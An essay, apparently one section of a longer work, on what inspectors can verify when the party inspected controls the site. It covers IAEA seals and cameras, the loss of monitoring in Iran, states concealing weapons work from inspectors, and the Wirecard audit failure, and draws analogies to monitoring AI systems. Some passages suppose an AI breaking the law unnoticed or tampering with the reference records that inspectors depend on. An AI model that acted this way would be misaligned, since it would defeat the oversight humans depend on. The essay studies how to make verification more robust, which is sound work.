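Canavan and colleagues could measure all these failures because they already knew the right answers. If people used such a method to catch AIs breaking the law in ways no human would notice, it could fail without anyone finding out until the damage was done. To test it on nerve agent production, people would need another way to learn what the reactors did on at least a few nights.

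## Can seals and cameras keep watch while inspectors are away?

Nuclear inspectors measure uranium or plutonium once, then lock it behind a seal or leave a camera pointing at it. On the next visit, they check whether anyone disturbed it while they were away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a nuclear inspection body linked to the United Nations, does this in countries that have agreed not to divert nuclear material to weapons. Its seals and cameras spend months in buildings that belong to the party it is checking.

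### Measuring once

The IAEA's basic method is accountancy. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare this with the operator's records and their own measurements. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) distinguishes three kinds of discrepancy:

- **Missing items.** Inspectors count fuel rods or containers and do simple tests on them.
- **Items with part of their contents missing.** They weigh the items and measure their radiation, which is accurate to within a few percent.
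- **Small amounts removed over a long time.** They send samples to a laboratory whose errors are typically below 1%.

Even good measurements can miss a significant amount of material in a large plant. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan can handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and 1% of that is 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Richter notes in *Containment and Surveillance* that the chance of detecting a diversion by measurement falls as the amount of material grows, which makes other safeguards more important.

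Those other safeguards are containment (walls, casks and the seals on them) and surveillance (mostly cameras). They can show that someone opened a container or moved something, but not how much is missing, so the IAEA treats them as a supplement to accountancy. They mainly provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that material already measured has not been moved or altered. Suppose a store holds 200 drums and each takes two hours to measure. Measuring them all again would take 400 hours, while checking 200 seals at five minutes each would take about 17. For some material, such as spent reactor fuel, there is no alternative. Operators put the fuel into thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open again, so an inspector has to rely on the original measurement and on evidence that the cask has stayed shut.

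In 2023, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission.

### One seal and one camera

*Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes how the IAEA uses its most familiar seal, a single-use metal cap. The IAEA numbers each seal and records the unique markings on its inner surfaces before issuing it to an inspector, who closes it on a container. At a later inspection, an inspector replaces the seal with a new one and takes the old one back to headquarters, where staff check that its markings match the record.

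To substitute another seal, the host would have to reproduce those markings. The IAEA keeps the reference copy out of the host's reach, so the comparison does not depend on the host's records. People checking the nerve-agent factories would likewise have to keep their reference copy where the AI could neither read nor change it. The drawback of the metal cap is that nobody knows whether the old seal was genuine until it reaches the laboratory.

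A seal on a lid also doesn't detect entry by another route. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) reviews containers whose walls also show signs of entry. One example is the DCM-C5, a camera module that the IAEA has almost finished converting its surveillance systems to use. Its housing is anodized aluminum, so a cut exposes metal of a different texture, and it has optical fibers that stop transmitting light if anyone cuts them.

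Inside the camera, a protected core holds the image sensor and cryptographic secrets, and has its own mechanism for detecting tampering. The camera takes pictures at set intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more. Cryptography lets the IAEA check that a picture came from this camera and that nobody has altered it since, even if it traveled over a network the agency does not trust. Before digital cameras, inspectors collected the film themselves and, Richter recalls, sometimes developed it in their hotels.

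These protections cover the pictures during transmission and in the archive. They do not show that the camera was pointing at the right place or that the scene was genuine. The IAEA therefore often compares the pictures with readings from radiation detectors. If a crane moves past a fuel pond just as the neutron count rises, the two records together are much easier to interpret than either one alone.

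Someone also has to look at the pictures. If all 1,376 cameras took just one every ten minutes, they would produce nearly 200,000 a day. Software picks out movement, and inspectors judge whether it fits what the operator declared. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency has authorized deep-learning analysis of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada. Such software saves inspectors a good deal of time, but they may never see movement it misses.

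### When the adversary owns the building

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that assessed the vulnerabilities of seals and other security devices. In *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, Johnston and Maerli (2003) criticize the IAEA's habit of adopting devices that American engineers had designed to stop theft from American facilities. The owner of such a facility wants the seal to work, and the adversary is a thief or disloyal employee who has limited access and may go to prison if caught.

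Under a treaty, the state being inspected is the potential adversary. It owns the nuclear material and the building where the cameras are mounted, and its staff often have unsupervised access to the equipment. It can insist on understanding and approving any device before installation, and security rules may require its own personnel to attach the seals while inspectors watch. Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state can have a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or small group. An AI running the factories could be even harder to guard against if it were better at engineering than the people who designed the seals.

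Johnston and Maerli cite the Los Alamos team's earlier assessments and conclude that existing seals were generally not secure enough for this situation. They call protecting cameras in a host's building "a largely unsolved problem". They also question leaving inspectors' instruments and calibration standards at the site between visits, protected by the same kinds of seal. If the host could get past the seal and alter a calibration standard, the inspectors might do every measurement correctly and still get the wrong answer.

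Defenders of the system replied that engineers had modified the seals for international use. According to Richter, for example, the metal cap seal that the IAEA was using by 1966 began as a US tax service seal, and Brookhaven National Laboratory later developed ways to solder it that made tampering harder. Johnston's team examined the customized seals and found the changes very minor. Both accounts may be accurate, since the changes could have made the seals stronger but still too weak to stop a state.

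The IAEA has since changed much of its equipment. By 2016 it was already using about 2,000 fiber-optic seals a year, typically alongside metal caps. It used about 16,000 of the caps a year. Closing a fiber-optic seal cuts some of its fibers at random, leaving a pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare on site. A newer passive seal, which inspectors can also verify on site, is gradually replacing the metal cap. A new electronic seal had reached eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. For some casks, the agency maps the closure weld with a laser and scans it again later.

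These changes answer part of the criticism. Checking a seal on the spot removes the delay and the journey to headquarters, but it does not by itself make the seal harder to defeat. The 2003 criticism concerned older seals, so it does not show how much harder the new ones are to defeat. Smartt and Gastelum of Sandia National Laboratories, which helps develop such devices, warned in 2015 that new technologies could give attackers an advantage over verifiers.

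Budgets also push the IAEA toward sharing equipment with those it inspects. Its 2025 report thanks national and regional safeguards authorities for supplying cameras for joint use and for developing software to review the data. That may be harmless, but it gives the inspected side a part in the instrument and the analysis. (Whether inspectors can trust electronics that someone else made is a problem of its own.)

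### What an intact seal is worth

Broken and intact seals differ in strength as evidence. Let q be the chance that a host can open a container and close it again without leaving signs inspectors would notice. Let b be the chance that a seal breaks innocently, for example when a forklift hits it. If a violating host always opens the container, an intact seal has a likelihood ratio of (1 − b) / q in favor of compliance, and a broken one has a ratio of b / (1 − q). The table assumes that the inspector starts 60% confident.

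| Chance of undetected opening (q) | Innocent breakage (b) | Confidence in compliance if the seal is intact | Confidence in compliance if it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 94% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 92% | 25% |
| 50% | 1% | 75% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |

Inspectors can trust an intact seal mainly if it is hard to defeat. They can treat a broken seal as a sign of cheating mainly if honest hosts rarely break seals, so a fragile seal can be a poor choice for a busy plant, where ordinary work scratches and damages equipment. The IAEA's digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended monitors exceeded 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025, so a camera that stops working for no known reason deserves an explanation.

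How well seals resist tampering is much harder to learn from experience. Suppose that all 26,000 seals checked in a year looked intact. Inspectors would see the same result whether nobody had tampered with the seals or someone had tampered with 50 and left no trace. The result therefore doesn't prove that the seals work, because it relies on the seals themselves to reveal tampering.

One way to estimate q is to pay skilled people to try to defeat the seals, as Johnston's team did. Another is to remeasure some of the sealed material anyway. If a host has emptied 20 of 200 sealed drums, an inspector who opens ten at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one empty drum. If the host has emptied only one, the chance is 5%. Random checks therefore limit how much a host can take from behind seals it can defeat, but they usually miss a small theft.

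An alarm also has to lead to a response. Johnston and Maerli note that guards at a domestic facility respond within seconds or minutes, whereas evidence of a treaty violation may emerge months later. Officials then take more time to analyze it, and they want especially clear evidence because an accusation has political consequences. A host that expects a slow and uncertain response may decide to risk breaking a seal openly.

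### Iran from 2021 to 2026

Remote transmission and electronic seals have helped the IAEA maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities in Ukraine that inspectors had trouble reaching during the war. In Iran, the agency lost continuity of knowledge in stages.

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that had given inspectors wider access to information and locations. The IAEA also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In June 2022, Iran had the monitoring equipment removed that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure uranium there, but they could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was building.

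On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on June 22. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this. It estimated the other 8 kg partly from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records, so a small part of the figure depended on Iran even before the inspectors left.

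In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By November, inspectors were back at many undamaged sites, but Iran ended the agreement the day the agency's governing board adopted a resolution on Iran that month. In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency could not tell from the images whether the vehicles were carrying uranium or rubble, and Iran did not grant its request to look inside. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the remaining inspections stopped.

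They resumed in June at only one facility, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. That month the IAEA's board noted that the agency had been unable to draw a conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it could not verify, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted it.

Little had changed by November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it did not know the new Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that inspectors should normally verify such highly enriched uranium every month. By then, they had not done so for 17 months.

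It is hard to tell how much this silence reveals about Iran's intentions. The bombing would have interrupted inspections whether or not Iran was hiding anything, so the original break is weak evidence of a violation. Iran's continued refusal to let inspections resume is slightly stronger evidence. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and quoted the head of the IAEA as saying that no technical reason prevented access. Earlier in November, Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while under threat of attack. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. A state that had diverted nothing might still hesitate to reveal where its uranium was, for fear that the information would reach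 the people choosing bombing targets. A refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation in peacetime, when an honest state has less reason to refuse.

### Starting again

Once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras, replacing them does not show what happened in the meantime. The IAEA would have to establish a new baseline, which means finding and measuring everything again and explaining any difference from the last verified figures.

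After the strikes, the IAEA proposed to begin with a special report from Iran on all its enriched uranium and updated design information for the damaged plants. Inspectors would then need access to the bombed sites to check both. If they found the whole 440.9 kg at the expected enrichment, they would have recovered most of what they used to know about that stock. If they found only 420 kg, the other 20.9 kg might be under a collapsed tunnel, or Iran might have moved it, and bomb damage could make it impossible to tell which. The head of the IAEA has said that the full stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, which works out at about 44 kg each, so the missing amount would be nearly half of what one bomb needs.

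A recovered stock would also say little about other material. Iran might have enriched more uranium somewhere else in the meantime, and inspectors could find all the old drums without learning of it. (How states have concealed undeclared sites is another matter.)

Centrifuges are harder to account for than uranium. The IAEA has not been able to see them being made since 2021, so it has no recent verified total to compare with a new count. Inspectors can count the machines Iran shows them, but that gives only a minimum. Purchase records and leftover raw materials might help them estimate how many more the workshops could have produced, but most of that evidence would have to come from Iran.

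## How have states hidden things from inspectors they hosted?

Seals and cameras cover only what a host has already shown to inspectors. A host that wants to hide a whole building has other means, because it controls most of what happens during a visit. It issues the visas, so it can delay a team or turn away its best specialist. It approves the routes and often sets the date. Its escorts hear every question, and it decides which employees are free to answer. It also declares beforehand which buildings are relevant to the agreement, so everything the inspectors see may be genuine even if they never see the hidden building.

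Hosts keep some control over what inspectors see even under very strict rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to help the IAEA do the same for nuclear weapons. UNSCOM could inspect any site without notice. But Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice of helicopter flights so that it could stand down its air defenses. Inspectors named a large block of airspace to disguise their destination, but that still gave Iraq useful clues. Iraqi escorts filmed every interview, which discouraged workers from speaking freely. In March 1996, Iraq kept a team outside a ministry for 18 hours, and when the inspectors got in, they found an incinerator burning.

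### Theresienstadt, 1944

During the Second World War, Nazi Germany held Jews in Theresienstadt, a fortress town in occupied Czechoslovakia, and deported most of them to camps and killing sites farther east. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first asked to visit in 1942. The ICRC's account, based on its archives, describes 22 months of negotiation in which the German authorities postponed the visit five times and improved the town's appearance. Prisoners planted gardens, painted buildings and rehearsed cultural programs, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, on holocaust.cz, adds that the organizers checked the visitors' route several times and banned disabled prisoners from the streets.

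On June 23, 1944, Maurice Rossel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and two Danish representatives visited the Theresienstadt ghetto, where they saw well-fed people, a fire drill and a concert. Nazi officials stayed with Rossel throughout. The only inhabitant he could talk to was the head of the Jewish administration, who gave a welcome speech. In prisoner-of-war camps, the ICRC normally insisted on private interviews because the camp authorities always had time to tidy up. It went ahead at Theresienstadt without private interviews, and Rossel reported that conditions were acceptable.

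Everything Rossel learned on the visit came through the host. The ICRC now argues that he recognized the staging, since he repeatedly expressed astonishment in his report and mentioned food that people could not get even in Prague. The filmmaker Claude Lanzmann, who interviewed him in 1979, thought the Germans had duped him. The ICRC has its own reputation at stake, and part of its case rests on guesses about why he took certain photographs. But the food was a real clue, because Rossel knew from other camps how short supplies were in 1944. Readers without that knowledge would have had little reason to doubt his report. Only evidence from outside the visit, above all from survivors, showed what he had not seen.

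### Soviet laboratories, 1991

British and American visitors to the Soviet Union had much better information before they arrived. In late 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at Biopreparat, defected to Britain. Biopreparat was nominally civilian, but it developed biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had promised to give up under a 1972 treaty. Under pressure, President Gorbachev invited the two governments to see some of Biopreparat's sites.

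David Kelly's *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) describes visits to Soviet institutes in which he took part. The governments first had to agree on the sites, the length of each visit and the conditions of access, which took so long that Soviet officials had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials closed the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing a quarantine that Kelly calls spurious. Officials in Leningrad said that the test chambers were for agriculture and that the milling machines ground salt. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials promptly contradicted them.

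The key evidence was Pasechnik's account, which had not passed through the Soviet authorities. The visitors knew from it where to look and which explanations to doubt. What they saw supported his account, although they never found conclusive proof. A second defector, who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, later confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. It then defined a site by its legal boundaries, which put suspicious neighboring facilities in the same compound off limits unless the visitors gave up another site. It never opened its military laboratories. The visits therefore provided good evidence about past Soviet biological weapons work but could not establish whether Russia had stopped it.

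### Iraq, 1991 to 1995

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared and missed a large weapons program elsewhere. At Tarmiya, Iraq was preparing to enrich uranium with calutrons, giant electromagnets based on a technology that the United States had used in the 1940s and few analysts still recognized. The plant looked unimportant from above because it had no security fence or visible power supply. It needed no fence because it stood inside a military zone, and a buried cable supplied its power from a substation several kilometers away.

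A human source and American satellites, both outside Iraq's control, helped expose calutrons that Iraq was hiding. Analysts had noticed large saucer-shaped objects in pictures of Iraq but could not identify them until the source helped. In June 1991, inspectors glimpsed calutrons on trucks heading into a barracks, but the trucks had gone by the time Iraq let the inspectors in. The satellites tracked the convoy to another base, where the inspectors caught up with it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

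Whenever inspectors proved one of Iraq's declarations false, Iraq issued another that admitted roughly what it thought they already knew. Tucker says the declarations increasingly resembled Western intelligence assessments. This resemblance didn't confirm either, because Iraq had fitted its declarations to the assessments. UNSCOM and the IAEA responded by keeping some of what they knew to themselves.

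Foreign suppliers gave UNSCOM a record that Iraq could not edit. In 1988 alone, they had sold Iraq nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients for culturing bacteria. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said the other 17 had gone to four regional clinics that had all burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year for diagnosis, so 17 tons would have lasted them at least 85 years. The media had also arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospitals normally buy small packages because the contents spoil soon after opening.

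Surprise inspections in Iraq became less useful after 1992. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' rooms and tapped their telephones, and several sites that were supposed to be inspected without warning were spotless. Finding nothing at those sites was therefore weak evidence that Iraq had nothing left.

On August 8, 1995, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Shortly before, Iraq had conceded that it once had an offensive biological program, according to the Middle East Policy Council. After the defection, Iraq led inspectors to a chicken farm, where crates of documents revealed much more, and claimed that Kamel had hidden them. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq Is Still a Threat, U.N. Says* reports that the revelations included a plan to divert nuclear material under international inspection to a crash program for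 a bomb.

Kamel gave his testimony outside Iraq, but the crates came through the Iraqi government, which could have removed papers before handing them over. An account published by PBS describes a revealing gap in the biological files, which covered research but contained nothing about putting the agents into weapons.

### North Korea, 1992

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives the amount as about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb. North Korea let inspectors take samples of the plutonium and of some waste from the separation.

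The samples contradicted North Korea's account. Plutonium comes in several isotopes, which are atoms of different weights, and their proportions depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Waste from the same batch should show a matching history. Americium also builds up in plutonium at a known rate after purification, so chemists can estimate when the plutonium was last separated. The IAEA's analyses pointed to several separations, not the one North Korea had declared. Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, told the Security Council in April 1993 that the waste and the plutonium were "like two gloves which don't match". The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown.

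In this case the host supplied the evidence that exposed it. It could choose which samples to hand over but not change the isotopes in them, and it apparently did not foresee how much inspectors could learn from those isotopes. A party that understood the chemistry better than the inspectors would probably make sure its samples matched.

The analysis could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Looking for the waste was more promising, since separating one kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic meters of waste. In September 1992, IAEA officials visited what looked like a one-story building containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a lower floor, which landscaping had hidden by the time of the visit. Other pictures showed a likely waste site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs.

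North Korea refused access to both places. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records North Korea's objections that they were military and that the IAEA was using another country's information. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspections. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance on April 1, when the agency still did not know how much plutonium North Korea had.

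North Korea has kept control of the evidence. The US government's audit office reported that North Korea would not let the IAEA monitor its tanks of liquid waste, where someone could remove or alter the contents (GAO 1998). 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) warned that demolishing the old waste site or building over it would make past activities harder to verify.

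### Kalaye Electric, 2003

In February 2003, an Iranian opposition group publicly named the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. According to Iran Watch's *Kalaye Electric*, Iran told the IAEA that the workshop was a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge parts. Iran denied that anyone had used nuclear material there. Iran's agreement with the IAEA did not require it to declare a workshop that only made parts, so the IAEA (2003) could only appeal to Iran's stated policy of transparency.

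Inspectors first saw the workshop in March but could not take samples until August. By then Iran had considerably modified the premises, saying that it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), issued that month, warned that the changes might affect the results of the sampling.

Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces or collecting soil, water or plants, then testing the samples for traces of nuclear material. Work with uranium scatters particles that are too small to see and difficult to remove completely. At Kalaye, the samples contained particles of both low and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October, Iran admitted testing centrifuges there with 1.9 kg of uranium gas. It had earlier blamed leaking valves for the missing gas. The IAEA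 described the admission in a second report in November.

The inspectors had obtained the particles themselves, after a tip from outside the Iranian government, but they needed Iran's help to explain them. Iran said that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% with centrifuges and that the particles had come in on imported parts. An official quoted in Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* complained that Iran had moved so much contaminated equipment that inspectors could no longer learn much from traces at other sites. The samples had helped to expose Iran's lie about testing, but in 2005 the IAEA judged that its findings tended, on balance, to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles, which were the most alarming.

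### When a known deceiver tells the truth

In 2002, Iraq said it had no banned weapons left. The United States and Britain did not believe it and invaded in March 2003. American-led investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq's denial was not entirely true, because it had developed missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but it was true of the weapons that mattered most.

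Kamel had already told the inspectors in Jordan on August 22, 1995, that Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its missiles, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*. He had turned against the government, so he had little reason to protect it, though he also took credit for ordering the destruction. But he said that Iraq had kept blueprints and two missile launchers as a first step toward resuming production. He first said that Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons after the inspectors arrived, then said it was before. One of the inspectors told him that they had found no traces of the destruction.

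Iraq destroyed weapons in secret and so lost its best chance of proving that they were gone. A state that was still hiding weapons would also have denied having them and been unable to prove it. Inspectors had also learned from the 1995 revelations that Iraq could hide far more than they had suspected.

A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how much such a record matters. If a verifier gives Iraq a 20% chance of having disarmed, and thinks a guilty Iraq could keep every inspected site clean with 90% probability, even a long series of clean inspections raises the verifier's belief that Iraq has disarmed only to 22%. If the verifier put the probability of successful hiding at 10%, the same inspections would raise that belief to 71%. With the same 10% probability, a host with no history of deception might start at 60% and reach 94%. Iraq's past therefore both lowered the starting belief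 and made clean inspections less informative.

In late 2002, Kelly wrote that it was "remotely possible" that Russia and Iraq had both truly ended their biological programs. He argued that distrust would remain until they accounted fully for what they had done. It is reasonable to ask this of a party that still has its records, but a party that has burned them may be unable to give a full account. It then has less reason to comply, because compliance no longer earns it much trust. A party giving up a secret weapon can avoid this problem by letting inspectors take samples and watch the weapon being destroyed, though it must first admit having it.

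### Getting evidence without the host's help

Satellites and spy planes depend on the host least. Arms-control specialists use the term "national technical means" for remote sensors that a state operates for itself. The host doesn't have to admit or escort anyone for these sensors to work, and they detected both the calutron convoy and the earthworks in North Korea. But they reveal little of what happens indoors. Iraq had a good idea of what American satellites could detect, because the United States had shared pictures with it during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraq built plants underground or inside existing buildings and moved equipment at night. It also used decoys. In July 1991, a team investigating missiles spotted by a satellite found that they were fakes.

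Inspectors who use another country's satellites also depend on what that country chooses to show them. American satellite photographs were so secret that UNSCOM's staff could not keep them for independent analysis. The staff had more independence with a U-2 spy plane on loan from the United States, because they asked for particular locations and received the developed film, although the United States still flew the plane.

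Inspectors depend on the host for access to take environmental samples, but the host has much less influence over the results if inspectors choose which surfaces to wipe and send the samples to their own laboratories. Sampling cannot reveal a building that nobody has told inspectors about, or detect work that uses no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Finding nothing in a newly refurbished room is weak evidence of innocence. If inspectors do find nuclear material, it may have come in on somebody else's equipment.

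The Additional Protocol reduces the host's freedom to decide what counts as relevant. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, trace its model text to a reform effort that ended in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol has to declare more of its nuclear activities, including workshops that make certain centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit more places. Iran would have had to declare its centrifuge work at Kalaye under the protocol. But joining is voluntary, and the state still writes the declaration. A state can also refuse access that inspectors have a right to, as North Korea did in 1993 when the IAEA requested special inspections under a power it already had.

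Short-notice visits depend on the host letting inspectors in quickly and on the inspectors keeping their plans secret. Tucker argues that such visits force a violator to hurry its cleanup, which makes mistakes more likely. The agreement with Russia provided for 24 hours' notice, but transport problems sometimes forced the visitors to give more, usually by announcing a Monday visit on the Friday before. Kelly thought the Russian sites were clearly prepared anyway. Even a surprise visit may reveal little at a factory that can make a small batch of chemical weapons and return to permitted work within weeks.

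Interviews need the most protection from the host, because it can punish witnesses or their families. It is safest to interview people abroad, without escorts or recordings that their government could obtain. Even abroad, the host may have a spy present. Tucker repeats a report in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that Kamel, at a meeting in Jordan, recognized the UN envoy's interpreter as a spy he had planted himself. Witnesses may also lie or know only part of the story, so inspectors need to check their accounts against other evidence.

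Human sources have told inspectors about things the inspectors could hardly have found on their own, including what went on inside Biopreparat. If an AI ran a chemical plant without human staff, there would be nobody inside to defect.

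## Why did auditors accept proof supplied by the audited company?

Financial auditors have a routine way to get evidence from outside the company they are checking. If a company's accounts list €10 million in the bank, its auditor, an outside accounting firm, can write to the bank to ask how much is there. Auditors call this external confirmation, and they also use it to check what customers owe.

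The international standard on confirmations, ISA 505, requires the auditor to control both the request and the reply. She decides which balances to check and whom to ask, makes sure the address is right, sends the request herself and receives the reply directly. The company usually still has to give permission, because a bank will rarely discuss a customer's account without it. But if the company can intercept the request or write the reply, a letter from the bank is little better as evidence than the company's own word.

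### Invented drugs and invented customers

American auditors adopted confirmation as a normal procedure after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company. Its president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. The company's accounts for 1937 showed assets of about $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist. Roughly half of the fictitious assets were recorded as drugs in Canadian warehouses and the rest as debts owed by customers.

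Musica's brothers, who also used false names, helped produce the orders, invoices and shipping papers. Price Waterhouse, the auditor, compared these papers with the accounts and found that they matched. It did not visit the warehouses or write to the customers, and the profession's rules did not then require it to.

In 1938, the company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, became suspicious of the firm that supposedly handled the Canadian trade. He took credit reports about it to Dun & Bradstreet, the agency named on them, and learned that they were forgeries. The next year, the American accountants' institute told auditors to watch companies count their stock and to confirm with customers what they owed.

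### Wirecard

Wirecard, a company near Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites. It said that partner firms did this work in countries where it had no license, mostly in Asia, and that a trustee held the proceeds on its behalf in escrow accounts. On paper, this business eventually produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit. By June 2020, the accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion.

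EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, reports that from 2016 to 2018 EY relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee, and did not check with OCBC, the Singapore bank that was supposed to hold the money. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

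EY had nearly discovered the truth in March 2016. The Irish Times, drawing on internal documents and trial testimony, reported that EY had asked the trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services, to confirm the balances at the end of 2015, which Wirecard put at about €150 million. A Citadelle director, Shan Rajaratnam, answered that his firm had held "no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries".

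So far, the confirmation had worked. EY had asked an outsider, and he had told the truth, apparently because nobody had coordinated the story with him. But on March 29, EY emailed Wirecard and asked it to "clarify the matter", which sent a question meant for an outsider back through the company. Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, replied that Citadelle had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that EY would surely get a second confirmation. Citadelle sent one the same day, addressed to Wirecard, saying that it did hold the €150 million.

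The second answer should have counted for little, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose EY was 95% sure that the money existed. A trustee that had the money might mistakenly deny it 2% of the time, while one that didn't might admit that half the time. The denial should then have cut EY's confidence to 43%. Once Wirecard knew about the problem, a reassuring second message was likely either way, say 95% of the time if the money existed and 90% if it didn't. That message would raise EY's confidence only to 45%. A confirmation from OCBC itself would have been far stronger evidence, if EY had found the right person at the bank without Wirecard's help.

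In later years, the forgeries were harder to spot because they reached EY through Citadelle. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, told the court that he had made fake bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name. The replies EY received came from an outside party, but Wirecard had written them. Singapore police charged Rajaratnam with 14 counts of falsifying documents.

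### The money that would not move

In 2019, Wirecard said the money had moved to banks in the Philippines. After the Financial Times questioned its accounts again that October, Wirecard hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to do a special audit. KPMG asked to see the authorization for a €50 million payment that Wirecard had received in 2018, supposedly from one of the escrow accounts. No authorization existed, so von Erffa forged one, as he later admitted to prosecutors (The Irish Times, 2022). He denied taking part in the wider fraud. In its *Bericht über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020), completed on April 27, KPMG did not accept the paperwork as proof and said it could not confirm that the money existed.

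According to The National, Christian Orth, a partner at EY, told a German parliamentary committee that his firm then asked Wirecard to prove the accounts were real by transferring €440 million out of them in four installments. Wirecard kept finding reasons to delay, and the money never came.

A transfer is harder to fake than a bank statement because somebody has to supply actual money, but it can still be faked. The €50 million arrived in 2018 even though the escrow accounts were fictitious, so it must have come from somewhere else. A company can borrow or recycle enough cash to pass a small test, but €440 million was probably too much for Wirecard to find.

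EY also had statements from two Philippine banks that the accounts were genuine. When it spoke to the banks' senior managers, they said the statements were "spurious". EY informed Germany's financial regulator and Wirecard's supervisory board on June 15, 2020. Before the end of the month, Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

### Was EY a victim?

EY says criminals deceived it along with everybody else. It describes an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and says even very thorough audit procedures might not have uncovered it. It has also argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee instead of the bank.

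This defense is partly right, because a trustee who passes on forgeries can make a confirmation fail even when the auditor handles it correctly. But it is weaker for March 2016, when the trustee told EY the truth and EY took the problem to Wirecard. Secrecy laws do not explain that choice. Even if the bank could not answer EY directly, EY could have asked for a test transfer in 2016 or refused to approve the accounts until it had better evidence.

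Parliament appointed a special investigator, Martin Wambach of the accounting firm Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's files. According to Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*, he found that EY's evidence came from Wirecard's own statements, not from neutral outsiders such as banks. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* adds that EY relied on executives' verbal assurances on important questions. In 2018, EY checked the Asian revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. Those confirmations contained inconsistencies that could have alerted it.

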